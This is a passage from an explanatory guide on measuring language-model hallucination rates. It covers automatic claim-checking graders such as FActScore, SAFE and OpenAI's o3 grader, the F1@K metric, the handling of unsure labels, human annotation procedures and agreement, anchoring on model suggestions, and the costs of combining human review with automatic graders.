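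Each claim then has to make sense on its own, so the grader replaces pronouns with names. If it misreads the sentence about Karl and writes "Ilse Varnholt became mayor of Innsbruck", it will later count an error that isn't in the answer.

Next, the grader discards claims that nobody can check. The praise for the book is an opinion, and if it stays on the list, a strict grader will find no proof and mark it as an error. But a grader can also discard too much. If it drops what the answer says about Karl's career as irrelevant to a question about Ilse, it misses one of the answer's mistakes.

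The grader then searches for evidence on the remaining claims. It may find a different Ilse Varnholt, or pages that mention the right one without giving any dates. If the search goes well, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilse Varnholt was born in 1898 | A university archive gives 1898 | True |
| Ilse Varnholt died in 1971 | An obituary gives 1973 | False |
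| Ilse Varnholt was Austrian | The archive agrees | True |
| Ilse Varnholt was a botanist | The archive agrees | True |
| Ilse Varnholt catalogued the mosses of Tyrol | A museum holds the catalogue | True |
| Her brother Karl worked on the catalogue | His name is on its title page | True |
| Karl Varnholt became mayor of Innsbruck | The city's list of mayors doesn't include him | False |
| Ilse Varnholt wrote a book about the mosses of Tyrol | A library holds a copy | True |
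| The book came out in 1934 | A bookseller gives 1934, the library 1936 | Unsure |

Two of the nine claims are false, so the claim-level rate is 22%. If the grader had kept the opening sentence as a single claim, the wrong death year would have made the whole claim false, and the rate would have been 2 out of 6, or 33%. If the grader had left out the false claim about Karl's career, the rate would have been 1 out of 8, or 13%.

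Real graders are inconsistent in this way too. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, ran one pipeline twice on the same responses. The two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

### FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for checking long answers claim by claim. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, and PerplexityAI searched the web. Freelancers split each biography into "atomic facts", starting from a list InstructGPT drafted, and other freelancers checked each fact against English Wikipedia. A system's FActScore is the share of facts in each biography that Wikipedia supports, averaged over the biographies the system wrote, so refusals don't count.

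InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects of the biographies became more obscure. All three systems made more errors towards the end of a biography.

Irrelevant facts lower a FActScore just as unsupported ones do, so subtracting the score from 100 doesn't give a hallucination rate. PerplexityAI fell 28.5 points short of 100, and the label counts imply that about 12 of those points were for facts Wikipedia didn't support and 16 for facts the freelancers marked as irrelevant, often text copied from search results. Facts labelled "not supported" aren't always false, either. Min and colleagues reread 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported facts and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13. Another seven looked false after they read the whole page, often because the page would have mentioned the fact if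 it were true. Five were subjective statements, three were labelling mistakes, one was irrelevant, and one came from a Wikipedia page that contradicted itself.

FActScore also averages the scores of individual biographies instead of pooling all the claims, which can change the result considerably. If 5 of 10 claims are false in one biography and 2 of 40 in another, the average of the two rates is 27.5%, but the pooled rate is 7 out of 50, or 14%. Testers who publish a claim-level rate should state which method they used.

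Because human labels cost $4 per biography, Min and colleagues built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact as true or false. For each system, the best variant came within 2 points of the human score. This closeness overstates how accurately the variants judge individual facts, because wrongly accepted facts cancel out wrongly rejected ones in the average. Labelling InstructGPT's facts at random would have missed its score by only 7.5 points. One variant was within 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT but 9.9 points off for PerplexityAI.

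### LongFact and SAFE

In 2024, Google DeepMind extended the method beyond biographies. Its LongFact set contains 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4, according to The Decoder. The accompanying grader, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), uses a language model to split an answer into facts, rewrite each one to stand alone, drop the irrelevant ones, and search Google for evidence on the rest. By default, it runs five searches per fact.

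Searching the whole web solves a problem with FActScore, which checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might correctly mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, but FActScore couldn't confirm this because it appears on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

Google DeepMind compared SAFE with crowd workers on 16,011 facts that the workers had already labelled. The two gave the same label to 72% of the facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right on a second look in 76 cases and the crowd workers in 19. If all the matching labels were correct, SAFE was right on about 93% of the facts (72% + 0.76 × 28%) and the crowd workers on about 77%. The true figures are probably lower, since both must sometimes have made the same mistake. SAFE cost $0.19 per answer and the crowd workers $4.

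The researchers called this performance "superhuman". In VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*, the AI researcher Gary Marcus objects that this may only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker". He has a point, because the comparison didn't include professional fact-checkers. The human labels also appear to come from FActScore, whose labels cost the same $4. If so, the crowd workers had only Wikipedia while SAFE could search the whole web, and some of their "errors" were on true facts that Wikipedia doesn't contain.

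In a later test, people could also use the whole web. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared three automatic graders with the majority label from three people on each of 786 facts from biographies.

| Grader | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70% | $0.02 | 1 minute |
| SAFE | 84% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
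| BAFE | 89% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

BAFE, Zhao and colleagues' own method, looks in Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't support. It beat SAFE despite running far fewer searches. Zhao and colleagues think this is because Google's short snippets often lack context, and many of them together can mislead the grader.

### OpenAI's two-step grader

OpenAI tested GPT-5's long answers to prompts from LongFact and FActScore, using its earlier model o3 as the grader. It published both grading prompts in an appendix to the system card.

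In the listing step, o3 reads the prompt and the response and lists up to 100 factual claims. Its instructions are to write self-contained sentences, replace pronouns with names, list a repeated claim only once, and ignore fiction. It should keep a claim only if the claim's subject appears in the prompt or is related to something that does. OpenAI's example is a two-sentence answer about Barack Obama that yields six claims, including that he is an attorney and that he served as president from 2009 to 2017.

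In the checking step, another instance of o3 that can browse the web receives the claims in groups of 10, along with the original prompt and response. It may run up to three searches per claim. It must mark each claim as true, false or unsure, explain why, and provide links and excerpts as evidence. Because the list follows the order of the response, related claims usually end up in the same group and can share evidence.

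The checking prompt also guards against mistakes in the listing step. If the evidence contradicts a claim as listed but doesn't contradict the original response, the claim doesn't count as an error. In the botanist example, a grader that could see the response would notice that the model had called Karl, not Ilse, the mayor. This safeguard can't recover a claim that the listing step left out.

OpenAI added a rule for tests in which the model couldn't browse. In these tests, a model may write that no reliable information about someone is available online when only the model lacks that information. The grader ignores statements like this, even if they are false.

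The table gives the share of claims that the grader marked as errors. "Browsing" refers to the model under test, since the grader could always browse.

| Prompts | gpt-5-thinking, browsing | o3, browsing | gpt-5-thinking, no browsing | o3, no browsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 0.7% | 4.5% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| LongFact, objects | 0.8% | 5.1% | 1.4% | 7.9% |
| FActScore biographies | 1.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 24.2% |

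OpenAI measured rates of 1% or less for gpt-5-thinking with browsing on all three sets. Without browsing, the reported rates for both models are only slightly higher on concepts but about four times as high on biographies. Biographies contain many dates, places and job titles, which models often recall badly but can easily look up.

Hallucination rates are probably underestimated more with browsing than without, so part of the measured gap between the two may not be real. A model that browses can copy a mistake from a web page, and the grader may then find the same page and mark the claim as true. A model that answers from memory is less likely to repeat a mistake that the grader will find online.

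In all six comparisons, o3's rate is 5 to 7 times that of gpt-5-thinking. Grader bias is unlikely to explain the gap, because the grader was o3 itself. The low rates also limit the number of false alarms, since a grader that marked 0.7% of gpt-5-thinking's claims as false can't have wrongly flagged more than 0.7% of them. But the results don't show how many errors it missed. OpenAI doesn't report how often this grader agreed with people; its 75% figure is for a different grader, used on ChatGPT traffic. It also doesn't give the number of claims per response or explain how "unsure" claims affect the rate.

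OpenAI's more recent results on flagged and other hard prompts also come from a grader with web access, but they are harder to assess because OpenAI has not published the grading prompts.

### How accurate newer pipelines are

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several pipelines on FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled. The last column shows the share of unsupported claims that the grader wrongly marked as supported.

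| Grader | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 | Unsupported claims passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 107 | 62.1 | 66% |
| FIRE | 38 | 69.3 | 48% |
| FActScore | 36 | 64.6 | 47% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 60.9 | 50% |
| VeriFastScore | 16 | 65.0 | 36% |
| EAVer | 3 | 74.1 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 72.2 | 42% |

VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence, and VeriFastScore trains one model to extract and check them in a single step. FIRE keeps searching until it can judge a claim true or false. EAVer, the researchers' own method, groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low, and reuses the evidence it finds. More searching doesn't seem to guarantee better grading, which Zhao and colleagues had also found.

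Even the best graders here accepted more than a third of the unsupported claims, so a hallucination rate based on their verdicts could be far too low. The comparison is imperfect because EAVer's developers ran it and because it scored only claims that the pipeline worded much as the human annotators had. Claude Opus 4.8 did well without searching, but a grader that works from memory will miss errors that it shares with the tested model.

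Other evidence suggests graders can also be too harsh. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already graded, half of them accepted and half rejected. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. If those figures held for a model that had half its claims rejected, its reported hallucination rate would be 50%, but its true rate would be about 34% (0.65 × 50% + 0.03 × 50%).

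These figures also imply that VeriScore missed only about 4% of the unsupported claims in that sample, compared with 50% on FaStFact-Bench. Amatya and colleagues graded answers from versions of a small Llama model, whose errors may have been easier to catch. They also counted a claim as unsupported if the evidence didn't settle it, which makes a strict grader look better. A grader's accuracy on one set of answers doesn't reliably predict its accuracy on another.

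It helps to test extraction and verification separately, as *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) does for the summaries Google shows above its search results. The verifier agreed with people on 98 of 100 verdicts and was too lenient on the other two. But 15 of 100 samples contained a wrongly extracted claim, so testing only the verifier would make the pipeline look better than it is. The verifier's task was also fairly easy, because it compared claims with the pages Google had cited and didn't have to find evidence.

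A claim checker's accuracy also depends on the subject. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) grades programs that search the web and write reports. Its claim checker was 95.2% accurate on FEVER, a standard set of general claims, and 87.3% accurate on SciFact-Open, a set of scientific claims.

### Saying less, and F1@K

Shorter answers can lower a model's claim-level hallucination rate. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths and found that 5.5% of the facts were wrong or unsupported at 100words, compared with 9.5% at about 500 words. They then tested whether early mistakes cause later ones by making the opening sentence false and having the model continue. The false opening had almost no effect on the accuracy of the rest. They concluded that a model starts with the facts it is most likely to get right and has to use less reliable ones as the text gets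 longer.

In an extreme case, Amatya and colleagues trained a small Llama model with FAITH, a method meant to improve accuracy. Its biographies then averaged 0.6 checkable claims, down from 28 before training. Although they contained almost no information, the model's share of supported claims, 37%, was the highest of the six models compared. On another set of prompts, it scored 10% with empty answers counted as zero and 78% with them excluded.

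Padding an answer with obvious truths can also lower its rate of false claims. If 2 of an answer's 10 claims are false, adding 10 true ones halves the rate from 20% to 10%. When Amatya and colleagues filtered out irrelevant claims, the share of supported claims fell by 4 to 15 percentage points for all the models that wrote long answers. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who checked the filter agreed with only 55% of its removals.

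LongFact's main score, F1@K, gives credit for the number of true claims as well as the share. The tester picks a number *K* of true claims that a good answer should contain. If an answer makes *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then

precision = *S* / *T*

recall = *S* / *K*, up to a maximum of 1

and F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two. When *S* is no more than *K*, this simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). The table compares a short, careful answer with a long, less careful one.

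| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1@10 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 | 9 | 90% | 90% | 24% |
| Long | 80 | 60 | 75% | 86% | 83% |

For the long answer at *K* = 64, recall is 60 / 64 = 94%, and the score is 2 × 60 / (80 + 64) = 83%. The short answer scores higher than the long one if the tester wants 10 true claims, but much lower if the tester wants 64. In *HalluLens*, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision on LongFact, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0% at *K* = 64 and 66.4% at *K* = 178.

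Testers often set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding a model that writes longer answers changes every model's score. Amatya and colleagues found that changing which models were compared could shift F1@K by more than 10 points for identical responses.

Until an answer reaches *K* true claims, F1@K can reward guesses that are probably wrong, as the F-score for short questions does. For the short answer at *K* = 64, adding a claim with even a 13% chance of being true raises the expected score.

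The score also gives every correct fact equal weight, regardless of its importance. Min and colleagues describe a biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but omits how she got back into the line of succession and became queen. Adding a trivial correct fact to that biography would earn the same credit as adding the missing explanation. Testers should publish the hallucination rate and the average number of claims alongside F1@K, so that readers can tell whether a model improved by being more accurate or by writing more.

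### Unsure labels and unreliable evidence

How a tester counts "unsure" claims can affect the measured hallucination rate more than the difference between two models does. In the botanist example, the rate is 22% if the unsure claim counts as sound, 25% if the tester leaves it out, and 33% if it counts as false. The relative effect is larger for accurate models. If 20 of 1,000 claims are false and 60 are unsure, the rate is 2% if the unsure claims count as sound and 8% if they count as false. VeriScore has no "unsure" label in its final score, so it counts a true claim it finds no support for the same as a false one. It is better to publish the separate shares of sound, false and unsure claims.

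More research doesn't always settle an uncertain claim. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts labelled claims as true or false, and their agreement was only 0.39 on Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like Cohen's kappa. Most of their disagreements were about how strictly to apply the standard. One claim was that most states openly consider the UN Security Council to have a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ on how much evidence "most states" requires. An AI judge reached a macro-F1 of 0.69 against the experts' final labels. Part of the gap between that and a perfect score must come from claims with no clear answer.

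The source used to check claims also affects the rate. Amatya and colleagues checked biographies first with web searches and then with each person's Wikipedia article. The switch lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and it changed their ranking. *FactAlign* (2024), however, reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE made very little difference, because the resulting counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82. But correlations can be high even when one source consistently supports fewer claims. Wikipedia articles on obscure people also probably leave out more than articles on the general topics in LongFact.

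Web pages can be wrong, and several may repeat the same mistake. The bookseller who dates Varnholt's book to 1934 might have copied the year from a chatbot. If two more sites copy the bookseller, a grader that counts pages will find three sources for a false date and only the library against it. Testers can reduce this risk by telling the grader to prefer original records and to count pages that copy each other as one source. A person should also read the saved excerpts for a sample of claims marked true, because no other check will show a disagreement when the evidence is circular.

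Facts can also change between the answer and the check. Adding a date to each claim, such as "as of March 2026", helps as long as the grader looks for evidence from that date. Saving the pages the grader used lets the tester regrade old answers against the same evidence.

### Why consistency isn't proof

Some methods avoid searching by asking the model the same question several times. SelfCheckGPT compares one response with the others and treats a claim as suspect if they don't support it. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. The entropy is the sum of −*p* ln *p* over all the groups, where *p* is the share of answers in each group. It is 0 if ten answers all give 1934, and 0.61 if seven give 1934 and three give 1936.

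High entropy is a useful warning, because a model that is guessing tends to give different answers each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. But a model that learned the wrong year from a popular website may repeat it every time. Answers can also differ without any being false, for example if the question asks for one of Varnholt's students and she had several. A hallucination rate based on consistency alone would miss the repeated mistake and count the true answers as errors.

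These methods also require access to the tested model, which a person checking a saved answer may not have. Min and colleagues left SelfCheckGPT out of their main comparison partly for this reason. SelfCheckGPT is better suited to choosing which claims to check first when there isn't enough time or money to check them all.

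## Human review and what it costs

Testers judge an automatic grader by comparing its labels with human ones, so errors in the human labels distort the grader's measured accuracy. Good human labels require a clear rule, suitable annotators and access to evidence, and checking one long answer can take a person half an hour. Most projects can therefore have people check only some of the responses, and how testers pick them limits what they can conclude from the labels.

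### A procedure for human labelling

Suppose a tester wants people to label 500 chatbot responses as hallucinated or sound.

1. Write down the criterion, including how it applies to borderline cases. Otherwise each annotator will make up a rule, and two people who agree about the facts will give different labels.
2. Choose annotators who know the subject, and have them practise on responses with settled labels. A layperson can check a quotation against a leaflet but may not notice that a dose is ten times too high.
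3. Give them the evidence. For a closed-domain task, this is the exact text the model received. For an open-domain task, it is a search engine, a list of preferred sources and enough time to use them. Annotators who work from memory will pass false statements that sound right. They also need a "can't tell" label, or they will guess.
4. Hide the grader's verdict, the other annotators' labels and the name of the model that wrote the response. If annotators can see one another's labels, high agreement may only mean that they copied.
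5. Have two people label an overlap, such as 150 of the 500 responses. With one label per response, the tester can't tell a careful annotator from a careless one.
6. Have a third person, ideally an expert, settle the disagreements, and keep the original labels. If the tester drops disputed responses instead, the hardest cases disappear from the results. If the tester keeps only the final labels, nobody can calculate how often the annotators agreed.
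7. Record a reason for each label, with the false passage, the evidence against it and the date. Without this, the third person has to start from scratch, and a later reader can't tell a labelling mistake from a fact that has changed.

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M3*, followed most of these steps. They took correct texts in English, Arabic, Hindi and Turkish and had a language model insert one error into each. Two native speakers of each language took a training session and received a written guide with examples. They then compared each original with its edited version, without knowing what type of error the model had been told to insert. They settled disagreements by discussion, which is cheaper than hiring a third annotator but may favour whoever argues more confidently.

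### Borderline cases

Borderline cases are common enough to change a hallucination rate, and three projects show how much a written criterion has to cover. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark hallucinated passages in answers that models wrote from supplied documents. For *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) had people label real chatbot conversations. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used two sets of labelled answers to Arabic questions, HalluScore and HalluTruthQA.

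| Response | Label | Project |
|---|---|---|
| States that a restaurant takes credit cards, which may be true but isn't in the source | Hallucination | RAGTruth |
| States that a restaurant lacks a feature when the source leaves that field empty | Hallucination | RAGTruth |
| Gives a wrong answer but admits to being unsure | Error, but not a hallucination | HalluScore |
| Answers "1945" when asked what year Nizar Qabbani graduated from Cairo University (he graduated that year, but from Damascus) | Hallucination | HalluScore |
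| Describes amphetamine when asked how to make it | Hallucination | Real conversations |

The last label is questionable because a response that doesn't answer the question may contain nothing false, in which case it wouldn't be a hallucination under the usual definition. Ren and colleagues put 85 of their 251 hallucinated responses in the category for conflicts with the user's request. Their hallucination rate is 31.4% of 800 responses, but it would be about 21% if none of those 85 counted. The rate under a stricter definition is probably somewhere in between, since each response received only one category and some of the 85 may also contain false statements.

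Niu and colleagues handled the first two cases in the table well by counting both as hallucinations but giving each its own tag. Anyone who prefers a looser rule can therefore recalculate the rate without paying for new labels.

### How often annotators agree

RAGTruth contains 17,790 responses from six models, which answered everyday questions, summarised news and wrote descriptions of restaurants and bars. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar subjects. Two of them labelled each response independently, and a third review followed when their labels differed considerably. The annotators found hallucinations in 43% of the responses. The rate was lowest for answers to questions (29%) and highest for business descriptions (69%).

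The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of responses but only 78.8% of passages. If each flagged about 43% of responses, their agreement on responses corresponds to a kappa of about 0.83. Agreeing on passages is harder because annotators have to agree on where an error starts and ends as well as whether there is one. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds at 20 to 32 weeks of pregnancy and says the best pictures come at 24 to 30 weeks. A model wrote that the best pictures come at 20 to 32 weeks. One annotator might mark only the numbers, another might mark the whole sentence, and a third might accept the sentence as a fair paraphrase.

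Agreement was lower on the real conversations. Ren and colleagues took 400 English dialogues from a public collection recorded in 2023, each with two questions and two responses. Three annotators with computer science backgrounds labelled the first 200, and the lead annotator settled disagreements. Their Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people, was 0.59. At the hallucination rate the study found, this implies that any two annotators disagreed on about 18% of the responses. One annotator labelled the other 200 dialogues alone, so nobody else could catch mistakes in that half of the data.

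Of the 400 dialogues, 40.8% contained at least one hallucination. The rate was highest for maths problems and for questions about dates and times, at 60% of responses. These figures cover 25 models from 2023, so they don't show how often current chatbots hallucinate. They also exclude stories and code, which the researchers considered too hard to judge objectively.

For HalluScore, two annotators labelled answers from 17 models to 827 questions, about 14,000 answers. They had a verified answer and supporting evidence for each question, and their agreement (kappa) was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every model.

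| Labels | What the annotators had | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| HalluScore | Verified answer and evidence | 0.94 to 0.98 |
| HalluTruthQA | Reference answer verified by an expert | 0.92 |
| RAGTruth | Source documents | About 0.83 (estimated) |
| Halluverse-M3 | Correct version of the text | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Real conversations | The conversation, with no reference answer | 0.59 |

### Why a supplied answer raises agreement

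An annotator who has a verified answer only has to compare the model's answer with it. Without a verified answer, the annotator has to notice that a claim is doubtful, search for evidence and decide whether to trust it, and two annotators can disagree at each step.

Suppose 30 of 100 responses contain a hallucination, and two annotators never flag a sound response. If a verified answer lets each of them catch 98% of the hallucinations, their kappa will be about 0.97. If they have to find the evidence themselves and each catches a random 80%, they will both flag about 19 responses and disagree on about 10. Their kappa will fall to 0.74, even though they apply the same rule. They will also both miss about one hallucination, which no third person will review because their labels match. If some hallucinations are harder to spot, both annotators will tend to miss those, so the number they both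 miss will be higher.

High agreement can also hide mistakes in the reference answers. If the verified answer is wrong, both annotators will probably follow it, and their kappa will stay high. HalluTruthQA reduced this risk by having an expert in each subject verify the answers and two research assistants review them. Disputed items went back to the expert.

Annotators also agree less when the question asks for finer distinctions. On HalluTruthQA, kappa was 0.92 for whether an answer was hallucinated, 0.86 for the broad type of hallucination and 0.80 for the detailed type. The Halluverse-M3 annotators also had to name the type of error, which may explain why they agreed less than the HalluScore annotators even though they had the correct text. A tester who needs only a hallucination rate can save money and get more consistent labels by asking for a yes or no and a reason.

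Low human agreement limits how well a grader can score. On the real conversations, the best of six models given only instructions had an F-score of about 64% against the final labels. The average F-score between two of the human annotators was about 74%. The best model was clearly worse than people, but the gap was about 10 points, rather than the 36 points between its score and a perfect one.

### Errors that people make

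People tend to miss false statements that look like the right answer. In the Qabbani example, an annotator who looks up the poet's graduation year will find 1945 and may pass the response without noticing that the question named the wrong university. Requiring a written reason helps, because an annotator who has to copy out the supporting evidence will probably notice the word "Damascus".

Annotators who lack expertise may accept an invented court case because it has a realistic name, or reject a correct technical claim because it contradicts what they learned at school. When crowd workers and Google DeepMind's grader SAFE disagreed about a fact, SAFE was usually judged correct on a second check, although the workers may have had less evidence. Experts cost more, so one option is for trained generalists to label everything and send experts only the claims they can't settle.

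Fatigue is a particular problem when hallucinations are rare. Someone who has read 80 accurate responses in a row may start to skim and miss the error in the next one. Short sessions help, and so does shuffling the responses so that tired annotators don't always reach the same model last. The tester can also add a few responses with known labels to see whether annotators' accuracy drops during a session.

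These test items need answers that nobody would reasonably dispute. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included such items in a labelling experiment, and annotators failed 11.6% of them. But the researchers had picked items on which most earlier annotators agreed. In one of the two datasets, 13 or 14 out of 15 had agreed, so a failure rate of 7% to 13% would be normal on those items even if everyone paid attention.

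The labelling software can introduce errors too. For RAGTruth, each page showed one source with the responses of all six models. This saves time because the annotator reads the source only once. But if five of the six responses make the same mistake, the annotator may start to think it is correct and doubt the response that gets it right.

### Anchoring on a model's opinion

Reviewing a grader's verdicts is very different from labelling responses independently because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Suppose a grader is wrong on 20 of 100 responses. Accurate annotators who can't see its verdicts will measure its accuracy as 80%. If they see the verdicts first and accept half of the mistakes, they will measure it as 90%.

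Schroeder and colleagues tested this effect with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community discussions, mostly about health and vaccines, and chose which themes from a list applied. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text beside the excerpt or already highlighted in the form. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

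The suggestions significantly changed which themes the workers chose. When the researchers scored the models against the assisted labels, measured performance rose significantly. The workers also felt more confident, so asking them how sure they are wouldn't reveal the problem.

The suggestions did not save time either. For the main set of excerpts, workers without help took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt, and those with suggestions took between 66 and 91 seconds. Part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

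Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts, so these results may overstate anchoring in hallucination labelling. An annotator who looks up a date can correct the model's mistake, but looking things up takes effort, and a tired annotator may skip it when the model's verdict sounds confident. Until someone runs the same experiment on hallucination labels, it is safer to hide the grader's verdict from annotators.

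### Blind and assisted review

Two recent projects checked model-written labels in opposite ways. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) used GPT-4o to label answers to English and Arabic questions. To check the labels, they drew 180 answers at random from three test sets and six models. GPT-4o had labelled half of these answers as hallucinated. An expert fluent in both languages saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, but not GPT-4o's label. The expert agreed with GPT-4o on 91.1% of the answers (95% confidence interval 87% to 95%), and kappa was 0.82.

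The design is sound and fairly inexpensive. Its main weakness is that only one expert labelled the answers, so some of the 16 disagreements may be the expert's mistakes. It also tests only whether GPT-4o can compare an answer with a reference, which is easier than finding the correct answer.

*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 and o3 to mark the errors in solutions to maths, science and coding problems, then treated those marks as correct when testing smaller detectors. To check the marks, human raters scored them from 1 to 5 for accuracy (whether the marked passages contained errors) and completeness (whether the marks covered the major errors). The raters used Gemini 3.1 Pro to help verify their judgements. The average score was 4.63 for maths and science and 4.55 for code.

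These scores are much harder to interpret than the CrossHallu result. An average of 4.6 could mean that nearly all the marks were good, or that 90% were perfect and 10% worthless (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6). The raters also saw the marks and a model's opinion before scoring, so anchoring could have raised their scores. The completeness score is especially doubtful, because an error that GPT-5, o3 and Gemini all miss is easy for a rater to miss too.

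Checking a long proof alone is slow and annotators miss things, so there is a reasonable case for giving them some help. Showing the model's assessment only after the annotator has recorded a label can provide most of the benefit without the anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes this method for a different task, labelling what a text reveals about its speaker. The model flagged cases that annotators had missed, such as the remark "This doesn't look vegetarian!" as a sign that the speaker was vegetarian. For a hallucination test, the tester should save both the first label and the revised one, and use the first to measure agreement with the grader.

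### Comparing the costs

Niu and colleagues paid their annotators $25 an hour. They don't report how long each response took to label, but if each label took 3 minutes, labeling all 17,790 responses twice would take about 1,780 hours and cost about $44,000, not counting any third reviews.

Simple labels cost less. Unaided workers in the anchoring experiment took 54 seconds per label, which would cost about 38 cents at the same wage. Their excerpts were about 100 words long and they didn't have to look anything up, so this is probably close to the minimum cost of a careful label.

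Open-domain answers cost far more to review because someone has to research each claim. At 3 minutes per claim, a short biography with nine claims would take 27 minutes to check, which would cost about $11 with one annotator and $22 with two. Crowd workers labelled biographies for FActScore at $4 per biography, but they checked only Wikipedia and started from a model-drafted list of facts. Automatic graders in later tests cost between $0.02 and $0.49 per biography.

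| | People | Model graders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per item | About $0.40 for a short text, $4 to $20 or more for a biography | $0.02 to $0.49 for a biography |
| Speed | About a minute for a short text, several minutes per claim if they have to search | 1 to 29 minutes for a biography, but many can run at once |
| Repeatability | Labels vary between people and as they tire | Fixed settings help, but repeated runs can still extract different claims |
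| Expertise | The tester can hire specialists, at a higher price | Broad, but with gaps that are hard to predict |
| Access to evidence | Can use archives, paid databases and phone calls | Limited to what the tester supplies or the search tool finds |
| Direction of error | Often pass plausible falsehoods, and may reject unfamiliar truths | Depends on the model and prompt, and some are far too lenient or too strict |
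| Privacy | Someone reads the user's conversation | Nobody has to read it, but the text may go to another company |

Strong graders are sometimes too expensive to use on large datasets. Min, Pang and colleagues found GPT-5 too expensive for labelling their training data, about 49,000 solutions, so they used a mix of cheaper models. They used GPT-5 and o3 to label only the much smaller test sets.

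Protecting users' privacy can change what a test measures. Ren and colleagues left out every conversation from which the original collectors had removed personal names or other details. This protects users and avoids confusing the annotators, but it probably also removes many questions about particular people, which models often answer by making things up.

### Combining people and graders

Human review is expensive and automatic graders are unreliable, so most large measurements use both. In one design, the grader labels every response, for example 10,000 of them, and people label a random sample of 300 without seeing the grader's labels. The tester can then estimate how often the grader is wrong and correct the hallucination rate accordingly.

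A simple random sample contains few flagged responses when hallucinations are rare. If the grader flags 2% of responses, a sample of 300 will include only about 6 flagged ones. The tester can instead draw 150 flagged responses and 150 passed ones, much as Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman did. The tester then has to weight the results by how common each kind is in the full set.

In another design, people check only disputed cases, such as responses on which two graders disagree. This focuses expensive human review on the hardest responses, but it can't show how often either grader is wrong. Suppose two graders label 1,000 responses, and both flag 50, both pass 850 and they disagree on 100. People find that 30 of those 100 are hallucinated and that the first grader was wrong on 40, but they don't learn how many of the other 900 it got wrong.

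| | If every label the graders agree on is right | If 60 of the 850 passed responses are hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 80 / 1,000 = 8% | 140 / 1,000 = 14% |
| First grader's error rate | 40 / 1,000 = 4% | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |

The human reviewers would see the same 100 responses in both cases, so the tester can't use their labels to determine which column is true. The first grader's 40% error rate on the disputed responses doesn't help either, because those responses are much harder than the rest.

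Shared errors on this scale are plausible. Ren and colleagues combined several graders by majority vote, and none of the combinations beat the best single grader. They concluded that the models tended to make the same mistakes. A tester therefore couldn't count on a third grader to catch most of the shared errors, though it would catch some.

A similar problem arises when an expert reviews only the cases where a grader disagrees with a human annotator. Suppose they agree on 90 of 100 responses, and the expert sides with the grader on 6 of the other 10. The grader's measured accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. If the grader and the annotator were both wrong on 5 of the 90, the grader's true accuracy is 91%, but the expert never reviews those 5. This kind of review can raise a grader's measured accuracy but never lower it. *WhoSaidIt* uses labels revised in this way as its reference, and Google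 DeepMind also rechecked only disagreements when it compared SAFE with crowd workers.

Disputed cases are still worth reviewing because they quickly show where the criterion is unclear or the grader's prompt is weak. A tester who can afford 300 human labels might spend 200 on a random sample and 100 on disputed cases. The tester should estimate the grader's error rate from the random sample alone and use the disputed cases to improve the instructions before the next run.

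## Testing the grader and correcting the rate

A tester can use a sample of human labels to measure how often the grader is wrong and adjust the hallucination rate accordingly. The adjustment fails if the grader and the people define hallucination differently, or if the people labelled a different model's answers. Even a valid adjustment can give a less precise estimate than the human labels alone.

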